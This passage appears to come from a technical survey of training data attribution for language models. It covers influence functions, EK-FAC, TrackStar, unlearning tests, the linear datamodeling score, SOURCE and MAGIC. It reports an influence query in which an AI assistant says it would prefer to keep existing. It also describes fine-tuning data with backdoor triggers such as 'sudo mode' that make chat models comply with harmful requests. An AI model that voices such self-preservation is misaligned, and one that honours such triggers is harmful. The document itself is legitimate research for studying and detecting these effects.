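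| LoRIF | Two short vectors per example and layer at rank 1, more at higher ranks | Each projected gradient has low rank, and a few directions hold most of the curvature | 511 GiB and 287 seconds at its most accurate, or 4.1 GiB and 3 seconds at its smallest |
| AirRep | One vector per example | An encoder can learn to predict the effects of training from the text | Training the encoder, then one encoder pass per text |

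## What influence scores find in training text

All these methods produce a ranked list of training texts. Some texts near the top are obviously related to the query, but others seem unrelated. A text that seems unrelated may rank high because of an error in the approximation, or because the model learned something from it that a human reader wouldn't expect. The first studies of large models mostly described the texts with the highest scores. In 2026 several groups also tested the scores by retraining without selected sentences or by making a trained model forget selected documents.

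### Many small contributions

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to score training texts for four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Their queries included factual sentences, code, arithmetic and role-play.

A small share of the texts had much of the influence. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues suspect that these figures understate the concentration, because the calculation left out negative scores, and many of the small positive scores may be noise that small negative scores would cancel.

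Each text still contributed little. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the text in the training data would raise the completion's log-probability by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. For the largest model, scores above 0.1 (a rise of about 10.5% in probability) were rare, and none of the eight queries in this analysis had a text with a score above 1. The model would need many such increases to make a completion of several sentences likely. Grosse and colleagues infer that it learned to produce these completions from many texts rather than by memorizing a handful.

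### Shared words and shared themes

For the smallest model, the texts with high influence scores often shared only a few words with the query, while for the largest model they tended to be about the same subject.

| Query | A high-scoring text for the 810-million model | A high-scoring text for the 52-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant says that it would prefer to continue existing | A history of Anglican bishops in America that contains the word "existing" | A science fiction scene in which a computer named Hal wants its crew to stay |
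| An assistant refuses to trade harmlessness for helpfulness | A comment on parody that contains the phrase "a race to the bottom" | A discussion of how to design the objectives of an AI agent |
| A word problem about selling clips | A legal text about the clips on an elevator hoist | A worked calculation of how many friends people have on average |
| An unfinished binary search in Python | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | A binary search in Java |

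For the query about shutdown, the smallest model's top 20 texts all shared short strings of words with the query. Simple factual queries were an exception. For the query that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index, even the smallest model's top texts often contained the answer.

These examples are illustrations rather than a random sample. The text about friends ranked second for its query and the Java program third, and Grosse and colleagues had already set aside texts whose scores came from only a few tokens. Still, the trend with model size was among their most consistent observations. Texts that show or describe similar behaviour had the most influence on the assistant's role-playing answers, so they think the models were imitating such texts rather than planning.

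They then translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish and checked whether the texts that had influenced the English version still scored high. Influence carried over between languages more strongly in larger models, which fits the idea that these models learn more from what a text is about than from its exact words.

The scores, however, depended heavily on word order. A text had a significant score only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion, and reversing the order reduced the score to nearly zero. If the query asks for the first president of the United States, a text that mentions the office and then George Washington can have a high score, but one that mentions Washington first has almost none, even though both contain the same fact. One might expect this from next-token prediction, because the second text trains the model to predict the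 office from the name, while answering the query requires predicting the name from the office.

### Facts and procedures

Later researchers used EK-FAC to compare how models answer 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on answers from two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

Answers to the reasoning questions rarely appeared in the most influential documents, which more often showed how to solve problems of that type, for example with a formula or a piece of code. A document also tended to have a similar influence on different questions of the same type, whereas the factual questions mostly depended on separate documents. If the models had solved the maths problems by remembering the answers, the most influential documents should have contained those answers and differed from problem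 to problem. The researchers concluded instead that the models had learned procedures from pretraining and applied them to new problems.

The content of the documents is probably the better evidence for this conclusion, because questions of the same type also share wording and answer format, which alone can make their gradients similar. Sindlinger and colleagues note that, for the factual questions, a document supporting the fact was among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

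### Stating a fact and teaching it

Chang and colleagues measured whether a text states a fact separately from how much it changes the model's prediction. They measured the change as the rise in the probability of the correct answer after one extra training step on that text. The two measurements can differ because a text can state a fact without changing the prediction much, perhaps because the model has already learned the fact, while another text can make the correct answer more likely without stating it.

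TrackStar's baselines were two search methods that don't use the language model: BM25, which matches words, and Gecko, which compares vectors from a separate text-embedding network. The methods searched 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts in one experiment and all of C4 in another.

| Method | Wikipedia: queries with the fact in the top 10 | Wikipedia: average rise in probability | C4: queries with the fact in the top 10 | C4: average rise in probability |
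|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41 points | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 79.4% | 0.31 points | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90 points | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

The search methods were much better than TrackStar at finding texts that state the fact, but training on the texts selected by TrackStar raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much. The Wikipedia data come with labels for the sentences that express each fact. An extra training step on these sentences raised the probability by 0.52 points, less than a step on the sentences selected by TrackStar.

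The second measure somewhat favours TrackStar because it takes a step from the finished model, the same model that TrackStar uses to compute gradients. A passage that taught the model a fact early in training may have almost no gradient by the end, so neither the score nor the extra step would reveal its role. Chang and colleagues suspect that this happened with some very common facts. For facts that appeared more than 10,000 times in C4, TrackStar's top ten included fewer passages stating the fact than it did for moderately common facts.

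For facts that appeared between 100 and 1,000 times, nearly 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of a name in it. Some partial matches could support a guess. For a query about where the runner Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a political scientist in California. The model gave the correct answer, Addis Ababa, and may have relied on an association between the first name and Ethiopia. For another query, about a man's native language, the top passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam.

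A smaller number of results seem to be plain errors. For a query about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top result was a podcast about video games and comics. Long, repetitive passages also got high scores, including one with repeated notices that an entry was available only in English. Chang and colleagues suspect that many weak matches within a passage add up, because the passage's gradient is a sum over all its tokens.

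They also searched for passages that influenced 1,592 of the model's answers that were marked wrong. For 28.5% of them, C4 contained a passage that supported the model's answer. Many of these answers were actually correct. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the data set expected "comedian".

TrackStar's results became more like those of a fact search as models grew and trained for longer, which agrees with the trend Grosse and colleagues saw. But neither study checked its scores against a model that had never trained on the relevant texts.

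### A test with the relevant sentences removed

Sindlinger and colleagues made that comparison in four steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and filter out the training sentences that carry it.
2. Train one model on all the data and another, with the same initial parameters, on the filtered data.
3. Keep only the queries that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
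4. Score the training sentences for these queries, and count how many of the ten with the highest scores carry the property.

The third step shows that the model's success on these queries came from the sentences the researchers removed, at least as a group. In earlier evaluations, researchers had mostly assumed such a connection.

The models were GPT-2-type models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of freely licensed text. Each grammatical query was a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and a model passed if it gave the correct one a higher probability. The largest model chose correctly in 86% of the pairs testing words like "anymore", which normally need a negation. Without the relevant sentences, its accuracy was 54%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

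Facts were harder to remove. Common Corpus supported few of the benchmark's facts, so Sindlinger and colleagues also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They counted a fact as supported if its two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together in at least ten sentences. Of 3,221 supported facts, the Wikipedia model got 20.5%, or about 660, right. They then filtered out sentences that contained both names, and sentences that contained only one if that name was fairly rare. The filtered model got only 261 of those facts wrong. It may have inferred or guessed the rest from other text, and the filter may have missed some ways of writing the names.

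Removing text about one fact could even help the model with another. For instance, after the sentences on Warsaw were removed, the model no longer treated Warsaw as a likely alternative to Prague for the capital of the Czech Republic.

### How many of the sentences the scores recovered

An ordinary influence score for a sentence reflects everything in it, including its topic and length. To isolate the property, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked each training sentence $z$ by the difference between its influence on the correct sentence $s^+$ and on the incorrect one $s^-$:

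$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^+) - I(z, s^-) = (g_{s^+} - g_{s^-})^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

Anything the two sentences contribute equally to the gradient cancels out. In practice, the researchers scaled all gradients to length 1, so the second equality is only approximate. The table shows the highest share of relevant sentences in the top ten. Every row except the last is for the largest Common Corpus model.

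| Property | Correct example | Highest precision in the top 10 | Best gradient method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars | 86% | K-FAC | Worse |
| Order of words in "which" questions | Which girls ran? | Up to 51% | K-FAC | About the same |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore | Up to 51% | K-FAC | Worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 30% | K-FAC | 100% |
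| Facts, Common Corpus | – | 35% | TrackStar | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | – | 26% | TrackStar | Worse |

Sindlinger and colleagues consider K-FAC the most consistent method, since it was also close to TrackStar on facts. Plain gradient similarity was the weakest throughout. Precision on reflexives was much higher for models trained on less data.

The comparison with BM25 depends heavily on the use of pairs. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ in one word, so BM25 only has to find other sentences with "himself". When the query is a fact, the pair differs only in the answer. The name that both sentences share then cancels out of the difference in BM25 scores, so any sentence that mentions France does as well as one that mentions both France and Paris. BM25 did much better when it ranked sentences by the correct statement alone, so these results don't contradict those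 of Chang and colleagues.

Outside such experiments, a user often has an output to explain but no matching incorrect version. For facts, "which" questions and sentences with "there", ranking by the correct sentence alone gave fairly similar results to ranking by the difference between the two versions, but it wasn't enough for reflexives and words that need a negation.

### The other sentences in the top ten

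A sentence that lacks the property counts as a failure in the precision figures, but most of these sentences had some grammatical connection with the query. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" can help with "The boy hurt himself", because both contain a pronoun that has to agree with "the boy". For the pattern with "anymore", the top ten also contained sentences with only a negation or only a word of the relevant type.

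Sindlinger and colleagues took the ten Wikipedia sentences with the highest K-FAC influence scores for each fact and sorted them into overlapping groups. Only 19% of the sentences contained both names in the fact, while 66% contained just one. Sentences with just one of the names are far more common in the data, and they can make an answer more likely in general without teaching the model the relation. A few others expressed the right relation about something else, such as by naming the capital of a different country.

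Another 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to normalisation, which scales both gradients to length 1. In a long sentence, a name's gradient mixes with those of the surrounding words, but in a short fragment the name makes up much of the gradient, so the fragment gets a very high score after scaling. Chang and colleagues had introduced the same scaling into TrackStar partly to stop long, irrelevant passages from dominating, so it seems to have replaced a bias toward long passages with a bias toward short fragments.

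The experiment was limited to one random seed per model and a sample of about 5 million sentences rather than the full training data. Sindlinger and colleagues also deliberately chose properties that seemed likely to depend on specific sentences, which should be easier to attribute than most behaviour. Larger models may behave differently, given how much the influential texts changed with model size in the study by Grosse and colleagues.

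The sentences without the property were not enough on their own, since the filtered model was trained on nearly all of them and still failed. They might have helped when the model could combine them with the sentences that had the property.

### Indirect evidence for grammar

Earlier work showed that language models can learn a grammatical pattern even when researchers remove every direct example of it, but not which other sentences they learn it from. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to look for those sentences, in models with 67 million parameters and a Wikipedia corpus of 2.4 million sentences.

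They studied 15 patterns, again using pairs of correct and incorrect sentences. Accuracy on such pairs has no useful gradient, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves every choice the same. They replaced it with a smooth loss,

$$-\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \log p(x^+) - \log p(x^-), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

where $m$ is the model's margin in favour of the correct sentence $x^+$. The gradient of this loss weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$. A pair that the model gets right with a margin of 3 has a weight of only 0.05, while one that it gets wrong by 1 has a weight of 0.73. The scores therefore show mainly which sentences would help with pairs that the model finds difficult.

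For each pattern, Dai and colleagues set aside the direct examples and took the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus. They removed these sentences, retrained from scratch and measured accuracy on pairs not used in the scoring. As a control, they instead removed random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words. They ran the experiment with five different sets of initial parameters.

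Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones in all 75 comparisons. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing the 60,000 sentences with the most similar words according to BM25. For the five patterns that had enough direct examples, it lowered accuracy even more than removing 60,000 of those examples at random.

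The damage was also specific. Removing the sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points and on other patterns by only 0.3. Accuracy fell more on related patterns than on unrelated ones, by an average of 2.2 points compared with 0.4.

A simple word search would miss most of these sentences, since their word overlap with the queries was only 15–33% higher than that of random sentences. They were much more likely to share some of the pattern's grammatical structure. For 11 patterns where this could vary, they met the structural conditions at 1.3 to 62 times the rate of random sentences (median 4.7). One query was about whether "themselves" or "itself" fits a subject that contains a relative clause. An influential sentence for it was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive pronoun but a simpler subject.

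The result is less trustworthy for patterns that the models had barely learned, which generally had the largest drops. On one type of question, the original models chose the correct sentence in only 31% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that for such patterns, the removal may only have shifted preferences about the artificial sentences in the benchmark. They didn't check a sample by hand to see how many direct examples the filters had missed.

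### Error or discovery

Some high scores have technical causes that researchers can identify, such as normalisation favouring short fragments. Others reflect something the model learned from, as retraining showed for indirect evidence in grammar. It is hard to tell from reading a single text which explanation applies.

Dai and colleagues suggest that grammar is a good test for attribution methods because linguists already have theories of which patterns are related. When they grouped the 15 patterns by shared influential sentences, they recovered three of the benchmark's five categories that contain more than one pattern. No comparable theory describes which texts should teach a model that Cadillac comes from Detroit, so if a method selects a strange text, the result is hard to interpret even if training on that text raises the probability of the answer.

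The query may also be part of the problem, because the loss on an answer reflects its wording and format as well as its content. Partly for this reason, *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses a direction that represents a concept inside the model as the query, instead of the loss on an example.

The influence of a text that looks irrelevant is best treated as a hypothesis until someone checks it by training. Dai and colleagues' retraining experiment supports such hypotheses for groups of 60,000 sentences, but it does not show that any particular sentence in a group mattered.

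### Scores for 576 kinds of text

Even if scores for individual documents are unreliable, averages over many documents may still be informative. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to OLMo3-7B, an open model whose pretraining data are public. They used an automatic classifier to sort documents into 24 topics, such as literature, and 24 formats, such as documentation. They then sampled up to 10,000 documents from each of the 576 combinations, or bins, for a total of 5.7 million.

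For each benchmark, the TrackStar scores in a bin were averaged over all its documents and all the questions. The 576 averages were then standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The query gradients came from the version of the model that follows instructions, and the document gradients came from the original pretrained model.

Four multiple-choice benchmarks served as queries. SocialIQA asks about everyday social situations and ARC-Challenge about science problems, while two parts of the MMLU benchmark test knowledge of social science and of science and technology. Mostly the same bins influenced the social science benchmark and the two science benchmarks, with documentation as the most influential format. These three influence profiles had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with each other, but SocialIQA's profile had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.22 with them, according to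 the project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026).

The bin of documents that the classifier labelled as both literature and customer support had an unusually high score of +16.0 for SocialIQA, but −7.3 for social science knowledge, −5.8 for science and technology knowledge, and −1.9 for ARC-Challenge. The squares of 576 standardised scores add up to about 576, and the square of 16 is 256, so this bin accounts for about 44% of the variation in SocialIQA's profile. Matlin and colleagues argue that the difference between the profiles isn't due to one bin, and they are largely correct. Based on the published figures, leaving out the bin would raise SocialIQA's correlations with the other benchmarks to about 0.35–0.37, which is still far below the correlations among the other three.

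Customer support documents about literature may well describe people's intentions and feelings, although they sound like an unlikely source of social reasoning. They are short, averaging 245 words, and contain a lot of dialogue and many uses of "I" and "you". However, averaging removes only random errors, so if TrackStar systematically gives higher scores to texts of a certain length or style for a benchmark, the average over 10,000 such texts will have the same bias. The classifier may also have mislabelled many of the pages it put in such an unusual combination.

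To test the scores, Matlin and colleagues used machine unlearning, which changes a trained model's parameters so that it performs worse on chosen texts. The first version of their paper describes unlearning 2,000 documents in each run. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the study's data page, gives a different design for the final results. For each topic, the researchers applied unlearning to the pretrained model, using either the 200 most influential documents or 1,000 random documents on the same topic. They repeated this with three random seeds, giving 72 comparisons per benchmark.

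Forgetting the influential documents lowered SocialIQA accuracy by a median of 1.6 percentage points more than forgetting the random ones, even though there were only a fifth as many influential documents. The extra drop was 0.2 points on each of the two knowledge benchmarks, and both confidence intervals included zero. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting the influential documents lowered accuracy slightly less than forgetting random ones.

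The SocialIQA scores therefore help identify which documents support the model's answers, but the evidence for the other three benchmarks is weak or negative. Unlearning is also only a substitute for retraining, because a model that has unlearned a document may not behave like one that was never trained on it. Matlin and colleagues selected documents by topic alone, so they did not test whether literary customer support, the bin with by far the highest score, was itself important.

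## Comparing influence estimates with actual retraining

The filtered-corpus test of Sindlinger and colleagues works only for properties that a filter can recognise in the training text. For a more general test, researchers remove random parts of the training data, retrain the model each time, and check whether the influence scores predicted how the model's results on the queries changed.

### The linear datamodeling score

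Removing one example from a large data set usually changes the model too little to measure, so the test removes many at once. It has four steps:

1. Choose a hundred or more random sets of training examples to remove.
2. Retrain the model without each set and record how much the loss on the query changes.
3. Predict each change by adding up the influence scores of the removed examples.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual changes.

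The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the average of this correlation over many queries. A score of 1 means the predictions ranked all the removals correctly, and a score of 0 means they did no better than guessing.

The earlier example, in which the model is the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 and the query is the value 2, can show the calculation. The influence function predicts that removing the 1, the 2, the 3 or the 10 changes the query's loss, which starts at 2, by 1.5, 1, 0.5 or −3. Suppose that the test removes two numbers at a time:

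| Removed | Predicted change | New mean | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +2.5 | 6.5 | +8.1 |
| 1 and 3 | +2.0 | 6 | +6.0 |
| 2 and 3 | +1.5 | 5.5 | +4.1 |
| 1 and 10 | −1.5 | 2.5 | −1.9 |
| 2 and 10 | −2.0 | 2 | −2.0 |
| 3 and 10 | −2.5 | 1.5 | −1.9 |

The rank correlation is 0.90. Only the last row is out of order, because removing the 3 and the 10 moves the mean past the query. The first prediction is too small by a factor of three, but this doesn't lower the rank correlation, which depends only on order. A high LDS therefore doesn't guarantee that a method predicts the size of an effect.

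In a neural network, the loss on the query also depends on the random initial parameters and the order of the data. Bae, Lin and colleagues therefore retrain 5 to 100 times on each of 100 subsets and average the results (*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, 2024). This requires up to 10,000 training runs, so the test is practical only for small models or short fine-tuning runs.

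### A negative result for fine-tuned chat models

A test that needs less compute uses fine-tuning data in which the responsible examples seem obvious. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) sets up three such tasks for two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, both fine-tuned with LoRA.

In the first task, the fine-tuning data mixed 20 harmful examples with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers, and the method had to trace them to the harmful examples. In the second task, the query belonged to a class, such as one of five emotions or one of ten types of arithmetic problem, and the method had to find training examples of the same class. In the third task, the training data contained backdoor phrases, such as "sudo mode", that make the model comply with harmful requests, and the method had to find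 the examples with the same phrase as the query.

Li and colleagues compared three gradient methods (Koh and Liang's stochastic estimate, the faster DataInf approximation for LoRA, and plain gradient similarity) with a method that uses no gradients and measures how similar the model's internal representations of two texts are. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was of the expected kind, with a range for the three gradient methods.

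| Task | Llama 2: gradient methods | Llama 2: representations | Mistral: gradient methods | Mistral: representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 20 of 40 | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% | 82.5–92.5% | 100% |
| Harmful examples, 20 of 250 | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% | 10.0–21.2% | 96.0% |
| Emotions | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% | 35.5–43.8% | 92.2% |
| Grammatical transformations | 14.0–39.0% | 100% | 32.0–54.1% | 100% |
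| Arithmetic problems | 98.0–99.0% | 100% | 94.0–96.0% | 100% |
| Backdoors, one phrase | 72.0–73.0% | 100% | 79.0–82.0% | 100% |
| Backdoors, five phrases | 26.0–42.6% | 100% | 16.3–20.0% | 95.7% |

On Llama 2, all three gradient methods did worse than picking at random, which would find a harmful example 8% of the time because 20 of the 250 examples were harmful. Perhaps a few harmless examples with large gradients topped the ranking for most queries, a known problem with unnormalised scores. On Mistral, representation similarity almost always ranked a harmful example first, but its top 20 contained only 16% of the 20 harmful examples, a weakness the table doesn't show.

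The tasks assume that the examples most like the query caused the answer. This gives an advantage to methods that look for similar texts, much as BM25 has an advantage at finding sentences that state a fact. In their one check by training, Li and colleagues fine-tuned new models on only the examples each method selected. For emotions and grammar, the examples selected by representation similarity gave better models, while for arithmetic all the methods did about equally well. This is evidence about which examples are useful to train on, but not about the effect of removing them from the full data set.

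### Three explanations for the failure

Li and colleagues first blame the approximation of the inverse Hessian. They argue that the Hessian of a large model has low rank, meaning that the loss curves in relatively few directions. With damping $\lambda$,

$$(H + \lambda I)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} I$$

with an error of about $\|H\|/\lambda^2$. The influence function would then be little more than gradient similarity, and the methods with and without curvature did often get similar results. But the approximation is good only where the curvature is small compared with $\lambda$. If the damping is 0.1, it replaces the correct factor of about 0.1 with 10 in a direction with curvature 10. A Hessian with few steep directions can still matter a great deal if the gradients lie mostly in those directions.

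They also blame unfinished training. When they computed scores at successive checkpoints, the gradient methods' accuracy was poor and varied between checkpoints, while representation similarity worked well throughout. This agrees with the non-convergence gap that Bae and colleagues measured in 2022.

Their last explanation is that influence functions are defined in terms of parameter changes, which need not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless examples moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13 and raised the rate of harmful answers by 0.24 percentage points. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved them the same distance but raised the rate by 90.71 points. Distance is therefore a bad measure of behavioural change, but an influence score multiplies the estimated parameter change by the query's gradient, so two changes of equal length can get completely different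 scores. The explanation would apply better if small changes in the query's loss failed to track the behaviour of interest, which this comparison does not test.

### Correcting for imperfect fitting

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, also start from the fact that language models rarely reach a minimum, but try to repair the scores. They point out that the pretrained model already has gradients on the fine-tuning examples, which reflect what it knew beforehand. They therefore subtract the score computed with the pretrained parameters $\theta_0$. They also average the score over the $N$ epochs of fine-tuning, because it varies with how closely the model has fitted the data:

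$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(\theta_i) - s(\theta_0)$$

Here $s(\theta)$ is a dot product of gradients, with no curvature correction. If a training example scores 5 before fine-tuning and 6, 8 and 7 after the three epochs, its corrected score is the average of 7 minus the initial 5, or 2. An example that rises from 1 to an average of 4 would score 3 and rank higher.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on summaries containing false statements. The task was to find the training examples that had taught the model the error. The average area under the curve (AUC) was 91.64%, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen responsible example ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so guessing would give 50%. The method did better than BM25, TracIn and TRAK, and it worked with Llama 2, Qwen 2 and Mistral. Gradient scores can work well on fine-tuned language models, at least for this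 task. But this is again a test of finding examples of a known kind, and Wu and colleagues chose it partly because retraining large models takes a lot of computation.

### SOURCE and the length of training

Unrolling handles unfinished training more directly by following an example's effect through the steps the optimizer took. Exact unrolling needs the parameters at every step. According to Bae and colleagues, the largest model anyone had applied it to by 2024 had 300,000 parameters.

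Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. Consider one segment with $K$ steps, a learning rate $\eta$, an average Hessian $H$ and an average gradient $g_z$ on the example. Each use of the example shifts the parameters, and every later step multiplies the shift by $I - \eta H$. Adding up this geometric series gives the shift caused by removing one of $n$ examples during the segment:

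$$r = \frac{1}{n}\left(I - e^{-\eta K H}\right) H^{-1} g_z$$

In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the formula multiplies the gradient by $(1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma})/\sigma$. Where the curvature is high, this factor is close to $1/\sigma$, as in the influence function. Where the curvature is near zero, the factor is close to $\eta K$, because the steps add up.

The factor behaves much like $1/(\sigma + \lambda)$ with $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$, so damping represents the finite length of training rather than being just an arbitrary constant that stabilises the inverse. For example, a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps correspond to a damping of 0.1. At a curvature of 0.01, the exact factor is 9.5 and the damped one is 9.1. At a curvature of 0.1, they are 6.3 and 5.

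The length of training can change the sign of a score. In the earlier example, the curvatures are 10 and 0.1 and the gradients are $g_z = (2, 1)$ and $g_q = (1, -1)$. Without the factor $1/n$, the score is +0.03 after a short run ($\eta K = 0.1$), the same sign as the dot product, and −6.1 after a long run ($\eta K = 10$), the same sign as the influence function.

With several segments, each later segment multiplies the shift from an earlier one by $e^{-\eta K H}$, using its own values of $\eta$, $K$ and $H$. The same calculation applies when fine-tuning follows pretraining. If fine-tuning has $\eta K = 10$, it erases almost all of a pretraining example's effect in directions with a curvature of 1 but keeps about 90% of it where the curvature is 0.01. Multi-stage influence functions require the user to choose a penalty $\alpha$ that sets how much of the effect remains, whereas SOURCE calculates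 this from the learning rate and the number of steps.

Bae and colleagues estimate the curvature with EK-FAC at six checkpoints, which takes about six times as much computation as an ordinary influence function. The largest model they tested was GPT-2, with 120 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They report that SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than existing methods, especially for models that had not converged or had gone through several training stages. SOURCE's main weakness is that it assumes gradients and curvature are stable within a segment. Using more segments makes this assumption more realistic but requires more computation.

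### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the derivative exactly. They first change the question. If training is random, the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f$ of the query's loss $f$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(f)$$

No attribution method can reduce the second part, because it comes from the randomness of training. Ilyas and Engstrom remove it by fixing the initial parameters and the order of the data. They then ask how this particular model would have turned out without some of its training data.

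Give each training example $i$ a weight $w_i$, which is 1 in the original run and 0 if one removes the example. With plain gradient steps on batches $B_t$, training follows

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{i \in B_t} w_i\, \nabla L(z_i, \theta_t)$$

MAGIC goes through these steps backwards. It starts from the query's gradient at the end of training, $\Delta_T = \nabla L(q, \theta_T)$, and at each step calculates

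$$\beta_{t,i} = -\eta_t\, \Delta_{t+1} \cdot \nabla L(z_i, \theta_t), \qquad \Delta_t = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, \Delta_{t+1}$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's loss. The vector $\Delta_t$ describes how the query's final loss would respond to a small shift in the parameters at step $t$. Adding up $\beta_{t,i}$ over all steps that used example $i$ gives the derivative of the query's loss with respect to $w_i$. One backward pass does this for every training example at once. With Adam, the same procedure also has to go back through the optimizer's running averages.

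For example, suppose a training run has two steps, the parameter starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. A step on $x = 10$ moves the parameter to 5, and a step on $x = 2$ then moves it to 3.5. For the query value 2, the loss is now 1.125 and its gradient is $\Delta_2 = 1.5$. Propagating this gradient back through the step on $x = 2$ halves it, so $\Delta_1 = 0.75$. The contribution of $x = 10$ is therefore $-0.5 \times 0.75 \times (-10) = 3.75$.

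Lowering the weight of the 10 by a tenth should therefore reduce the loss by 0.375. Rerunning the two steps with the lower weight gives a reduction of 0.344. For complete removal, the predicted reduction is 3.75, more than the whole loss, while the true reduction is 0.625. The derivative is exact, but extending it in a straight line is accurate only for small changes to the data.

In real training runs, one example is a much smaller part of the data. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets containing 1% of the training examples and retrained. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, their method, MAGIC, had an LDS of 0.96, against about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma, a language model with 2 billion parameters fine-tuned with LoRA, its LDS was 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. MAGIC also closely predicted the actual loss values. Its accuracy fell when the removed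 sets were larger, such as 20% of the data.

The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage, because they are designed to predict the average over many training runs rather than the outcome of one run with a fixed seed. Still, the result matters for the debate about fragility because it shows that a straight-line prediction can be nearly perfect for a fine-tuned language model if the derivative is correct. Much of the error in other methods must therefore come from how they approximate the derivative or from what they are designed to estimate.

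MAGIC requires a smooth training process, in which a small change in the weights given to training examples causes only a small change in the derivative. Many standard training recipes don't meet this condition. Training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point can be enough to fix the problem, but MAGIC then can't estimate the influence of the data used in those steps.

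MAGIC's other limit is that its computation time grows in proportion to the number of queries. Storing the model's state at every training step would take too much memory, so MAGIC saves a few states and repeats parts of the training run to recover the rest. Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. One query on CIFAR-10 takes about 15 minutes on an A100. EK-FAC and TRAK take 20 to 100 times as long, but their computation time hardly grows with more queries.

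Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this cost by sharing backward passes between queries. Because differentiation is linear, one pass can start from a weighted sum of many query gradients and return the same weighted sum of their influence scores. They choose the combinations so that they can reconstruct each query's scores, which takes an additional forward pass for each backward pass.

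One test of this used 500 queries and 100 backward passes. With 1% of the data removed, the LDS was 0.45 for an image classifier and 0.55 for a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories. With a separate pass for every query, the scores were 0.91 and 0.995, respectively. Using a fifth of the passes cut the LDS by about half.

The experiments also showed a conflict between minimizing total error and achieving a high LDS. Chen and colleagues' other algorithm recovered the table of scores for the image classifier with a relative error of only 0.16, but its LDS was lower, at 0.34. A few queries with very large scores dominate the total error, so an algorithm can have a low total error and still get most queries wrong.

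### A distribution of trained models

Retraining with a fixed seed measures an example's effect on one particular model. Someone deciding whether to license a data set, for example, would want to know what effect to expect across training runs in general. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that training should be treated as drawing one sample from a distribution of possible models, and that an attribution method should predict how removing an example changes that distribution.

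Variation between training seeds offers another explanation for the poor leave-one-out results of Basu and colleagues. Suppose removing an example raises the average loss on a query by 0.001, and the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between one run with the example and one without it would be almost entirely noise. Even with 5,000 runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference would be as large as the effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that the leave-one-out effect is "not broken, just noisy". A low correlation with a single retrained model may therefore be weak evidence that an influence estimate is poor.

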